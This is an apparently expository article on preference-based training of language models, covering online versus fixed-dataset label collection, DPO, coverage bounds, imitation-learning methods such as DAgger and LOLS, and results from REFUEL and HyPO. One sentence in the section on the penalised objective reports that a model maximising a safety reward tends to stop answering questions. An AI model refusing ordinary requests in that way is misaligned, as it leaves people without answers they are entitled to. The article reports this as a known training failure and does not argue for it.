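# Collecting preference labels by comparing the current policy's responses with a reference

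## How preference labels are collected from the current policy

Preference training methods adjust a model using judgements that one response is better than another. They are best known for their use on large language models, which write text in reply to a prompt. Developers first train such a model on a large amount of text and on examples of good answers. They then train it on preferences so that it favours the answers people like. The same methods work on simulated robots and video games, where people compare short clips of behaviour.

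Most of the literature calls this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries things out and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. Somebody has to write the formula for that number, which isn't possible for many tasks. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) give the example of a robot that helps people around the house in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trace the alternative, learning from comparisons, to two independent papers from 2011. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that people could compare two clips consistently much more easily than they could score them. They taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in under an hour.

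A developer can pay for a fixed set of labelled response pairs before training begins, or keep collecting labels during training. To collect a new label, the developer samples a context, has the current model respond, and asks a person or another model whether that response is better than a second one. This takes more work than using a fixed set, but the labels describe the model's current behavior rather than that of an earlier model, which differs more from the current one as training goes on.

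### Fitting a reward to comparisons

A context x is the input the model responds to, which may be a prompt, a conversation so far, or a state in a multi-step task. A policy π is the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses, where π(y|x) is the probability of response y given context x. Sampling from the policy twice on the same context can give two different responses, which a judge can then compare.

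To learn from the resulting labels, most methods assume that every response has a hidden reward r(x,y) and that the judge tends to prefer the response with more of it. The usual form of this assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Christiano and colleagues liken the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

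The Bradley–Terry model allows for judges who make errors, but it assumes that errors become rarer as the gap in reward between the two responses grows. People also make mistakes on easy comparisons, so Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the human answers at random. Bradley–Terry also excludes circular preferences, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends its proofs to a more general model that has no hidden reward, but most results in this area assume Bradley–Terry.

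Fitting the reward means working backwards from labels to rewards by maximum likelihood, that is, choosing the reward function under which the observed labels were most probable. If y⁺ is the preferred response in a pair and y⁻ the other, training minimises the sum over all labelled pairs of

−log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻))

Developers usually build this reward model from a copy of the language model, replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single number. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a given prompt would not change its result. Developers can therefore learn from the labels that one answer is better than another, but not whether either is good. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, that the chosen answer is often just the less bad one, and that sometimes every answer offered is wrong.

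### The penalised objective and DPO

Training a model to always give the response with the highest estimated reward works badly. The estimate is reliable only for responses like those that judges have seen, and a model trained hard against it will come to favour responses whose reward is overestimated. Even an accurate reward may capture only part of what people want. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that a model which simply maximises a "safety reward" tends to stop answering questions.

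Practitioners therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, π₀, the frozen model from which preference training begins. The policy they look for maximises

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The number β sets how much the penalty counts. This problem has an exact solution:

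π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

Each response keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Dividing by the total, which papers write Z(x), makes the probabilities add up to one. (Notation is a trap in this literature. Xiong and colleagues write η for the penalty weight itself, while Wu and colleagues use η for its inverse, so a large η means a strong penalty in one paper and a weak one in the other.)

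Suppose a prompt has just three possible responses, A, B and C, and β = 1/3.

| Response | Reward | Starting probability | exp(r/β) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| B | 1 | 0.09 | 20.1 | 1.81 | 0.27 |
| C | 2 | 0.01 | 403.4 | 4.03 | 0.60 |

The best response, C, rises from 1% of samples to 60%. With a stronger penalty (β = 1), it would reach only 6%.

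The table assumes that the fit recovered the rewards exactly, but a fit from few labels is noisy. A hundred pairs drawn from the starting policy will contain C about twice, most likely against A, and no outcome of those two comparisons leads to the true reward gap of 2 between them. A Bradley–Terry judge prefers C both times with a probability of 78%, and prefers each once with a probability of 21%. After a split, the best estimate is that C is no better than A, and if B's reward is estimated correctly, the new policy gives C a probability of 0.4%, less than it started with. If C wins both, the likelihood keeps rising as C's reward rises, so without a cap on rewards the fitted policy would give C nearly every time.

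Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does the same fit without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the exact solution and turned it round, so that the reward is a function of the policy:

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

For text, Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is too expensive to estimate. But it is the same for both responses to a context, and Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the chance of each label in terms of the policy alone, and DPO adjusts the policy to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is

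−log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)))

In the example, C has become about 60 times as likely as it was, and A about 0.15 times as likely. The logarithms of these ratios differ by 6, and multiplying by β = 1/3 gives 2, which matches the reward gap between C and A.

DPO settles what to do with labels once they exist. It leaves open where the responses come from.

### The collection loop

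Collecting labels from the current policy, meaning the policy at the present stage of training, goes as follows.

1. Sample a context.
2. Draw a response to it from the current policy.
3. Obtain a comparison response to the same context.
4. Ask a person, or a judge model, which of the two is better, and record the label.
5. Refit the reward to the labels. With DPO, refit the policy directly.
6. Make the resulting policy the current one and go back to step 1.

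Wu and colleagues analyse almost exactly this procedure, with one label per round, the comparison response drawn from the starting policy, and a refit on all the labels so far. Systems that train real language models work in batches. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a method that takes 64 prompts at a time. For each prompt, it samples sixteen responses from the current policy and sends two of them, picked at random, to be compared. It then adjusts the reward model and the policy slightly before the next batch. One pass through the 200,000 training prompts takes about 3,100 rounds. That pace was possible because the preference labels came from a simulator, a larger model trained on real human feedback, rather than from people.

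Human labels take longer to collect. Lambert describes commercial suppliers who deliver them in weekly batches over a contract of perhaps six weeks, and explains that practitioners have loosened the term "on-policy data" to fit this schedule. In reinforcement learning, the term means responses from the policy that the next update will change, but in preference work it often means responses from the same family of models, perhaps a version or two old.

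Implementations also differ in how much earlier data they keep. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop that fits each new policy only to the newest batch, whereas *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) keeps adding to one dataset.

The methods also differ in which policy they measure the penalty from. Xiong and colleagues always use π₀, but they note that some similar methods use the previous round's policy. Asghari and colleagues use a running average of recent versions. If a second round in the three-response example started from the new probabilities, with the same rewards and the same β, C's probability would rise from 60% to 98%. Resetting the starting point each round gradually weakens the penalty, and the policy drifts towards plain reward maximisation.

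Offline collection does not gather new labels as the policy trains. In the standard recipe described by Rafailov and colleagues, developers sample both responses from the starting policy, have people label them, and train on the result. Developers often skip the sampling and reuse a public dataset, whose responses may come from other models. Either way, the data stay fixed while the policy changes. Christiano and colleagues trained a player of the video game Pong on labels collected only at the start of training. It sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

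In the example, about two of every hundred pairs drawn from the starting policy contain C. If one response in each pair comes from the improved policy instead, about sixty do. But the policy improves only after somebody has sampled C and a judge has preferred it, and ten pairs from the starting policy have an 82% chance of not including C.

### Coverage

Coverage is the name for what changed between those two batches: how well the sampled responses represent those that a good policy would give. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, define it through a ratio of probabilities. Let μ be the distribution that the responses come from and π the policy one hopes to learn. Then take the largest value, over all contexts and responses, of

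π(y|x) / μ(y|x)

A coverage figure of 1 is perfect, and larger values are worse. With the starting policy as μ and the solution in the table as π, the ratio is 0.15 for A, 3 for B and 60 for C, so the coverage figure is 60. C, the response that matters most, appears in the data a sixtieth as often as it would if the responses were sampled from the solution. Sampling from the solution would bring the figure down to 1. If a good policy gives some response that μ never produces, the figure is infinite. Bounds on what can be learned from a fixed dataset get worse as the figure grows.

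The penalty keeps the ratio finite. Wu and colleagues show that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, a response's probability under the optimal policy is between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β) times its probability under π₀. This range is narrow when β is large, but at β = 0.1 its upper limit is already about 22,000.

For long texts, the largest probability ratio is an overly strict measure of coverage because it treats every response as unrelated to every other. In practice, a label on one polite, well-sourced answer also provides information about similar answers. Kim and colleagues instead measure coverage by features, the properties of a response that its reward depends on. They check whether the sampled responses vary enough along each feature that varies under the target policy. Their measure never exceeds the largest probability ratio and can be far below it.

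### "Greedy" and "reference"

Two words in this literature have more than one meaning, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions about what a theorem or experiment covers.

The greedy policy of Wu and colleagues solves the penalised objective using the current reward estimate, with no allowance for uncertainty. The policy is still random, and in the example it gives C 60% of the time and A, the worst response, 13% of the time. The greedy response, by contrast, is the single response that the current estimate ranks highest, which is C in the example. Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, include the greedy response in every pair they label, and choose the other response by adding a bonus for uncertainty to the estimated reward.

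A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, without using reward estimates. As *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) explains, this only approximates the most likely whole response. That response need not be good; under the starting policy in the example, it is A. Greedy decoding is also a poor way to collect labels because it gives the same response each time. Asghari and colleagues use it to evaluate a finished policy, but they sample from the five most likely tokens at each step to generate pairs for comparison.

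"Reference policy" most often means the frozen model in the penalty, here called the starting policy. But *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses the phrase for the opponent whose responses the evaluated policy has to beat. The two can be the same policy, as they are for Wu and colleagues and for Xie and colleagues, who both draw the comparison response from π₀. They differ in online AI feedback, a method that *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes. There, both responses come from the current policy and a language model picks the better one, while the penalty still refers to the frozen model. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) compares the model's response with a known correct answer instead of a response from another policy.

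### Three choices in the loop

Whoever runs this loop must choose where the contexts come from. If each context is a single prompt, they choose a pool of prompts to sample from. In a task with many steps, a context is a state that earlier actions led to, so they must choose which policy takes those actions (researchers call this rolling in). A policy that learns only from states it would not reach itself may fail in the states it does reach.

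The current policy's response can be compared with one from the starting policy, the current policy itself or the best policy learned so far. If responses from the chosen policy almost always lose or almost always win, each label is nearly predictable.

The last choice is which pairs to label. Xie and colleagues use the term "passive exploration" for methods that, like the basic loop, rely on the policy's randomness to produce new responses. Deliberate exploration changes the objective or the choice of pairs so that responses with uncertain rewards are tried. This requires computing an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty, and the aim is to need fewer labels.

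## Proofs and tests on multi-step tasks

It matters which policy produced the contexts when earlier actions affect later contexts. A chatbot's first answer becomes part of the context for its second, and a coding agent that edits the wrong file has to continue with that edit in place. Researchers in imitation learning first worked out how much worse a learner can perform when it learns only from another policy's contexts. In that setting, the learner copies an expert, and each label is the expert's action rather than a preference.

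### How errors compound

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning: record an expert doing a task of T steps and train the learner to predict the expert's actions. Suppose that on the expert's states the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε. Suppose also that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the expert pays nothing. Until its first mistake, the learner meets only states like those in the recordings. After it, the learner may be somewhere the expert never went, and in the worst case it pays 1 at every remaining step. The first mistake falls on step t with a probability of at most ε, and it can then cost T − t + 1. Adding this up over all steps gives

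ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

which grows as εT². Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, use the rounder bound T²ε. With ε = 0.01 and T = 50, the sum is 12.75 and the rounder bound is 25. If mistakes are independent, the expected cost in this worst case is 10.9. A learner whose mistakes had no effect on later steps would pay only εT = 0.5.

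Now suppose the learner has the same error rate ε on the states it reaches itself. The expert takes every step in a first run, the learner takes the first step and the expert the rest in a second, the learner takes the first two steps in a third, and so on until the learner takes all T. Each run differs from the previous one in who takes a single step. The learner and the expert disagree on that step with probability ε, and a disagreement adds at most u to the total cost when the expert finishes the task. Each change therefore adds at most uε to the expected total cost, and all T changes add at most uTε.

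The number u measures how well the expert can recover from one wrong action. With u = 1 the bound is 0.5, and with u = 5 it is 2.5. If one wrong action can ruin the task, u may be as large as T, and the bound is 25 again.

Ross and colleagues propose DAgger (dataset aggregation), which aims for a low error rate on the states the learner itself visits. It starts by cloning the expert. In every later round, the learner acts, the expert gives the action it would have taken in each state the learner visited, and the learner trains on all the data so far. Ross and colleagues prove that after roughly uT rounds, at least one of the resulting policies does worse than the expert by at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error rate of the best single policy on all the states collected. The proof assumes unlimited samples in each round and a training method whose average regret goes to zero. If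 no policy that the model can represent copies the expert well on those states, ε stays large and the guarantee is weak.

In a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space, behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, since the expert's laps were nearly identical and showed no recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger helped much less in handwriting recognition, where the learner's past output affects only one input, the previous letter. It raised accuracy there from 83.6% to 85.5%.

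Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning from fixed recordings can do better than the εT² argument suggests. That argument converts a given error rate into a loss in performance, but does not establish how low the error rate gets with n recordings. They assume a deterministic expert that the model can represent, the same parameters at every step, and training by maximum likelihood. Under these conditions, the gap between the clone's performance and the expert's grows only linearly with T, and no interactive method can improve on this without further assumptions. They still think that the benefits of interactive methods others have seen in practice are probably real, and that existing theory is too coarse to explain them.

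Their result counts complete recordings. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts labelled states instead and proves that, by that measure, interactive labelling can beat cloning when mistakes are easy to recover from. Buyers of preference labels usually pay per comparison, which is closer to counting labelled states.

Recent tests on coding agents mostly favour training on states the learner itself reaches, with some help. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, let a student model start fixing a bug and handed over to a stronger model at a random turn. They then trained the student on the stronger model's turns. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, this improved on cloning by a relative 14% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Training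 the student on its own turns could make it much worse, even when they kept only the successful runs.

A weak student left to act alone often fails early, and the teacher then labels hopeless states. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, therefore mix teacher and student turns and reduce the teacher's share over time. Their students with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the same benchmark, 3.9 and 3.6 points more than the best alternative, in which the student always acted alone. Other evidence suggests that new samples from the current policy are not always necessary. Mu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, sampled conversations from a fixed policy, gave more weight to those with high rewards, and matched or exceeded reinforcement learning methods that generate new conversations throughout training.

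### Judging an action by what follows

DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of learning to drive near a cliff. After the car goes over the edge, the expert steers straight ahead, which is easy to copy, so a learner that drives off at once can still agree with the expert most of the time. Their method, AggreVaTe, instead labels an action with the total cost from that point on. To collect a label, the learner acts until a random time (rolling in) and tries an action, then the expert finishes the task (rolling out).

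These labels assume that the learner will later do about as well as the expert. Ross and Bagnell describe a case in which it can't. The expert takes a short, narrow road between cliffs. No policy available to the learner can drive this road safely, although some could manage a longer, safer one. AggreVaTe still favours the narrow road, because the expert does well on it.

*Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) therefore introduces LOLS, a method in which the learner always starts the task (rolls in) and either the teacher or the learner, chosen at random each time, finishes it (rolls out). One test was dependency parsing, which means finding the word that each word in a sentence depends on, called its parent. The figures are the percentage of words for which the parser found the right parent.

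| Teacher | Who rolls in | Teacher rolls out | Random choice | Learner rolls out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Teacher | 87.2 | 89.7 | 88.2 |
| Optimal | Learner | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Bad | Teacher | 68.7 | 65.4 | 66.7 |
| Bad | Learner | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

The bad teacher picks an arbitrary legal move at each step. When it rolls in, the parser does poorly regardless of which policy rolls out. When the learner rolls in, the parser reaches 89.4% with LOLS but only 75.8% if the bad teacher always rolls out. Chang and colleagues conclude that rolling in with the teacher is always bad, but the table has one exception. With an optimal teacher and the learner rolling out, the parser scored 88.2% when the teacher rolled in and 86.9% when the learner did.

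They also prove that both weaknesses can be severe. If the teacher rolls in, the learner may get no examples from a state it later reaches, and can do as badly as possible there. If a poor teacher rolls out, a good action can look bad because the teacher acts badly afterwards. LOLS guarantees a policy that either improves substantially on the teacher, or roughly matches it and would gain little from changing any single decision. But reaching a policy that no single change would improve can take a number of updates that grows as 2^T, where T is the number of steps. For 50 steps, 2^T is about 10^15.

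### Asking for a preference only when the best action is unclear

AggreVaTe and LOLS need to observe costs. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) gets similar guarantees from comparisons alone. It begins with AURORA, a one-step method for a learner that faces one context after another and has A possible actions in each.

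1. Keep every preference function that fits the labels so far. Each one predicts, for any context and pair of actions, which the expert would prefer and how strongly.
2. For the new context, list the action that each of these functions ranks highest.
3. If they all agree, take that action and ask nothing.
4. Otherwise, draw two actions independently from the same distribution over the list, ask the expert which is better, and update the set of functions.

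At first, AURORA draws actions uniformly from the list. Once its estimate of the total regret passes a threshold of order √N, where N is the number of rounds, it draws actions with low estimated rewards less often. The two draws can be the same action.

The bounds depend on two further quantities. The gap Δ is the smallest margin by which the best action beats any other, over all contexts. The eluder dimension d is roughly the length of the longest series of comparisons in which each can still surprise a learner that has fitted all the earlier ones. For a finite set of preference functions and logistic labels, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are

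regret ≤ min{√(AN), A²d/Δ}

queries ≤ min{N, A³d²/Δ²}

With A = 2, d = 10 and Δ = 0.1, the second term in each bound becomes smaller than the first after 80,000 rounds. Both bounds then grow with N only through the logarithms. Before that, the query bound is no better than asking every time. Sekhari and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on √(AN) in the worst case. Any method that achieves √(AN) must ask a number of questions proportional to N on some problem with a gap of √(A/N).

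The multi-step version, AURORAE, runs a separate copy of AURORA for each of the T steps. At each step, the copy proposes two actions and, if it is unsure, asks the expert to compare them. Neither action has to be one the expert would have chosen. The learner then takes one of the two at random, so the contexts come from its own behaviour. The expert is assumed to prefer the action that would lead to more reward if the expert took over afterwards. In AggreVaTe's terms, the learner rolls in and the expert rolls out, but here the expert only judges how the rollout would go, without performing it.

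Over N episodes, both bounds grow by a factor of T, and the regret bound gains a term that works in the learner's favour:

regret ≤ T × min{√(AN), A²d/Δ} − Adv

Regret here is measured against the expert, so a negative value means the learner did better. Adv is the sum of what the expert could gain in each state the learner visits by changing one action there and then carrying on as usual.

Suppose that every trip starts at a junction where the expert always takes the main road out of habit. If asked to compare the two roads, the expert correctly judges that the side road leads to a reward one unit higher. DAgger would learn to take the main road, whereas AURORAE learns to take the side road. Adv grows by at least 1 per trip, while the first term grows at most as T√(AN). Again ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound turns negative after 5,000 trips when T = 50 and A = 2.

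The learner can therefore beat an expert who judges better than they act. But it still relies on the expert's continuation, so it has the weakness that Chang and colleagues found in rolling out with a poor teacher. An action that leads to a good result only if followed by better play than the expert's may lose the comparison. Sekhari and colleagues ran no experiments and leave practical implementations to future work. Their bounds are also hard to apply to free text, where A is the number of possible responses and two good answers may be almost equally good, making Δ tiny.

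### REFUEL: comparing two continuations of a conversation

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies rolling in and out to dialogue. Its method, REFUEL, picks a turn at random and lets the current policy talk to a simulated user until that turn. At that turn, it samples two replies from the current policy and continues the conversation from each one to the end. A reward model then scores both full conversations. The difference between the scores is an unbiased estimate of how much better one reply is than the other when the current policy continues the conversation.

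REFUEL fits the next policy π to these differences by least squares. For two replies y and y′ to context x, it makes

β log(π(y|x)/πₜ(y|x)) − β log(π(y′|x)/πₜ(y′|x))

as close as it can to the difference in scores, where πₜ is the current policy. DPO uses the same expression with the starting policy π₀ in place of πₜ. REFUEL thus penalises movement from the previous round's policy, and its penalty weakens over the rounds in the way described earlier.

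In most preference training on conversations, developers take a logged conversation, treat everything before the last reply as one long context, and train only the last reply. The model then learns to finish conversations that another policy began, but in use it has to continue its own, a mismatch that REFUEL removes.

To measure how much it matters, Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on conversations of up to five turns, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model playing the user. They also trained the model on only the last reply, using three other methods: DPO, REBEL (the single-turn method that REFUEL extends) and RLOO (a reinforcement learning method). GPT-4 compared the trained models' conversations with the original model's on 500 test prompts. The average win rates over the five turns were as follows, in percent.

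| Source of contexts | Source of responses | DPO | REBEL | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged | Logged | 45.8 | 46.7 | 46.4 |
| Logged | Current policy | 51.6 | 51.5 | 44.3 |
| Current policy | Current policy | 53.7 | 54.2 | 48.0 |

Taking new responses from the current policy, with the contexts unchanged, added 5.9 points for DPO and 4.8 for REBEL. Taking the contexts from the current policy too added another 2.0 points for DPO and 2.7 for REBEL, and 3.7 for RLOO.

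REFUEL, which trains replies at every turn, averaged 56.6%. The closest comparison is a version of REBEL that also trains at every turn and samples new replies, but starts from logged contexts. It averaged 54.2%. REFUEL was 3.1 points behind on the first turn, level on the second, and between 4.0 and 6.2 points ahead on the last three, as one would expect if the problem builds up over a conversation. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the pattern across turns is better evidence than any single difference. REFUEL also beat the 70-billion-parameter model on turns four and five, though that model had a higher average, 61.2%. All the feedback came from models, so the experiment tests the source of contexts but not what human labels would add.

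### Human-written histories and single prompts

If developers use logged conversations as contexts, the questions can come from real people, and nobody has to build a simulated user. However, the model doesn't practise recovering from its own earlier mistakes. If developers train only the last reply, the model also can't learn that asking a clarifying question early on would have led to a better answer later.

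A partial remedy is to keep the human questions in their original order but have the model write all the replies. Gao and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness conversations, where REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons with the untrained model. REBEL, which trains only the last reply, won 80.2% with the model's own replies in the context and 79.6% with logged ones. On a second dataset, UltraInteract, the figures were 79.6%, 73.4% and 70.4%, in the same order. REFUEL moved further from the starting policy than REBEL did with its own replies in the context, so some of its lead may come from a weaker effective penalty. The user also cannot react to what the model wrote, because the questions are fixed in advance, so a follow-up may concern something the model never mentioned.

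*Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) uses another compromise. It scores new replies at points within conversations that users have had with the model since its last update, without simulating the rest of each conversation. The contexts are therefore at most one update old. The paper also notes that collecting preferences between whole long conversations is often impractical.

None of this applies when each context is a single prompt from a fixed pool, because the model's answer to one prompt doesn't affect which prompt comes next, so every policy faces the same contexts. REFUEL's guarantee bounds how far the current policy falls short of a better one, and the bound contains the product of two coverage figures. The first measures how often the current policy reaches the contexts that the better policy would reach, and the second measures how often it gives the better policy's responses.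 With single prompts, the first figure is exactly 1.

When a judge compares complete answers to a single prompt, any advantage of sampling from the current policy has to come from the responses it adds to the data. This holds even if one treats each token as a step and the text so far as the state. Early mistakes in a long answer do affect what follows, but those intermediate states are part of the responses being compared.

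## Proofs on what a fixed dataset costs

For single prompts, theorists have compared the number of labels needed when every response comes from the starting policy with the number needed when each batch of responses comes from the policy trained on the previous batch. Poor coverage multiplies the number of labels needed for a given accuracy when the dataset is fixed, but with fresh batches it mainly determines how large the first batch has to be.

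### Responses missing from the data

DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities of responses in the data, and more labels of the same kind do not fix this weakness. Xiong and colleagues show that even with unlimited data, a policy can minimise the loss by getting those relative probabilities right, whatever probabilities it gives to all other responses.

Song and colleagues turn this into a failure case with three responses, where the starting policy gives only the first two. Suppose DPO underestimates the reward of both by 0.1, with β = 0.1. The difference between them is still correct, so the error doesn't affect the loss. But each now has only exp(−1), or 37%, of the probability it should have, and the remaining 63% goes to the third response. Since the starting policy never gives that response, the KL penalty is infinite, and the policy is as bad as possible under the penalised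 objective. DPO's loss contains β, but it applies the penalty only to responses in the data.

To rule this out, DPO needs what Song and colleagues call global coverage, which means that π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) has a finite upper limit that holds for every possible policy π, including one that always gives the response least likely under π₀. A language model gives every text some probability, so a limit exists, but it is at least as large as the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^235 possible texts of 50 tokens.

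Reinforcement learning can manage with less. In the version that they analyse, the developer fits a reward model to the same fixed labels, then repeatedly samples from the current policy, scores the samples with the reward model and applies the KL penalty to them. If the policy drifts towards responses that π₀ hardly ever gives, they turn up among the samples and the penalty pushes back. When the reward model's outputs stay between −R′ and R′, the final policy's KL from π₀ is at most 2R′/β. Coverage then matters only for policies within that distance, a condition called local or partial coverage. If E is the reward model's mean squared error on responses from π₀, the loss in the penalised objective is at most of order

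C_global × √E for DPO

C_local × √E for reinforcement learning

C_local is never larger than C_global and can be far smaller. It may still be large, because a policy with a modest average KL can give a few responses many times their starting probability. The result also depends on bounded rewards, which developers usually ensure by clipping or rescaling. A reward model with unbounded outputs could fail on the same three responses.

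Nobody labels any new pairs in this analysis. It therefore explains why fresh samples help, but not what fresh labels add.

### HyPO

Song and colleagues used the result to repair DPO. HyPO (hybrid preference optimization) keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on new, unlabelled responses from the current policy. It needs no reward model, but sampling during training takes extra compute. They tested HyPO on summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge and three runs per method.

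| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The theory predicts the fall in KL, which is large compared with the variation between runs. The gain in win rate is less certain for the smaller model, where the standard deviation between runs was about 2.5 points for both methods. HyPO's win rate was still lower than that of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, in earlier work on the same task.

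They also trained the last four layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for general chat. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers with those of a GPT-4 model, HyPO raised the length-corrected win rate from 26.0% to 30.7%, and DPO raised it to 28.4%. On MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations on a ten-point scale, DPO lowered the average from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO lowered it only to 8.09.

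### What careful use of fixed data can achieve

DPO needs global coverage, but not every method that learns from a fixed dataset does. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a fixed set of preferences is enough to learn a policy that competes with any policy the data cover, even if the data cover no others. Their method keeps every reward function that fits the labels well and picks the policy that does best under the least favourable of them. Researchers call this pessimism. Song and colleagues consider the method too hard to compute for language models.

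Pessimism removes the need to cover bad policies, but the learner still pays for covering the good one. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, proved that under a KL penalty, the number of samples has to grow in proportion to the coverage figure of the optimal policy. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, then found almost exactly how many a learner needs when it observes noisy numerical rewards. With S contexts, A possible responses and coverage C, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the number is

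S × A × C × min{1/(βg), 1/g²}

where g is the gap between the learned policy and the best one on the penalised objective. No method that uses only samples from π₀ can do much better in the worst case. For free text, S × A is astronomically large, so the formula is useful for its factor C and not as an estimate.

The method that achieves this takes the average observed reward for each response and subtracts an allowance for uncertainty. With one context, three responses and 95% confidence, the allowance is 0.44 for a response seen 100 times and 3.1 for one seen twice. Because the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the response seen twice will almost always rank below the other. This keeps the learner from favouring a response because of a few lucky rewards, but a good response that π₀ rarely gives will also rank low until the data contain many examples of it.

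The factor C is specific to the KL penalty. Zhao and colleagues also studied penalties that rise more steeply as a response's probability moves away from its starting value, and proved bounds for them that contain no coverage figure. But changing the penalty also changes which policy is optimal, so using one of these penalties would not give the same policy as a KL penalty.

### A second batch from the updated policy

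Updating the policy once can be enough to change how the number of labels needed depends on coverage. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) analyses a method with two batches. The developer collects the first batch from the starting policy, fits a reward to it and computes the resulting policy. The second batch comes from that new policy, and the final fit uses both batches.

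They measure coverage by how much a small error on typical responses can grow on rare ones. If two candidate reward functions have a mean squared difference of 0.01 on responses from π₀, their squared difference on any response is at most D² × 0.01. With D² = 100, two functions that differ by 0.1 on typical responses could differ by 1 on a rare one.

The first batch has to be large enough to bring the reward error below β on every response. An error of β changes the factor exp(r/β) by at most a factor of e, so the policy computed from this batch gives each response roughly the right probability. In the proof, the remaining ratio is at most e⁴, or about 55, however bad the starting policy's coverage was. The second batch then only has to make the estimate precise. Apart from constants, logarithms and the complexity of the reward functions, the sizes are

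first batch: D²/β²

second batch: 1/(βg)

With β = 0.1, D² = 100 and g = 0.001, each batch has 10,000 labels, for a total of 20,000. If coverage multiplied the second term, as it does with fixed data, that term would be D²/(βg), or 1,000,000 labels. The comparison somewhat favors the two-batch method, because that method's D² covers every response and can be much larger than the coverage figure for the optimal policy alone. For preference labels, both batches are larger by a factor of e^B, where B is the range of the rewards.

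Zhao and colleagues point out that the schedule suits human labelling because the developer needs only one intermediate policy and does not have to collect labels while the model trains.

### How coverage improves from batch to batch

Kim and colleagues extend the analysis to many rounds of ordinary DPO, in which both responses in each pair come from the current policy. They assume policies of the form

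π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(θ·φ(x,y))

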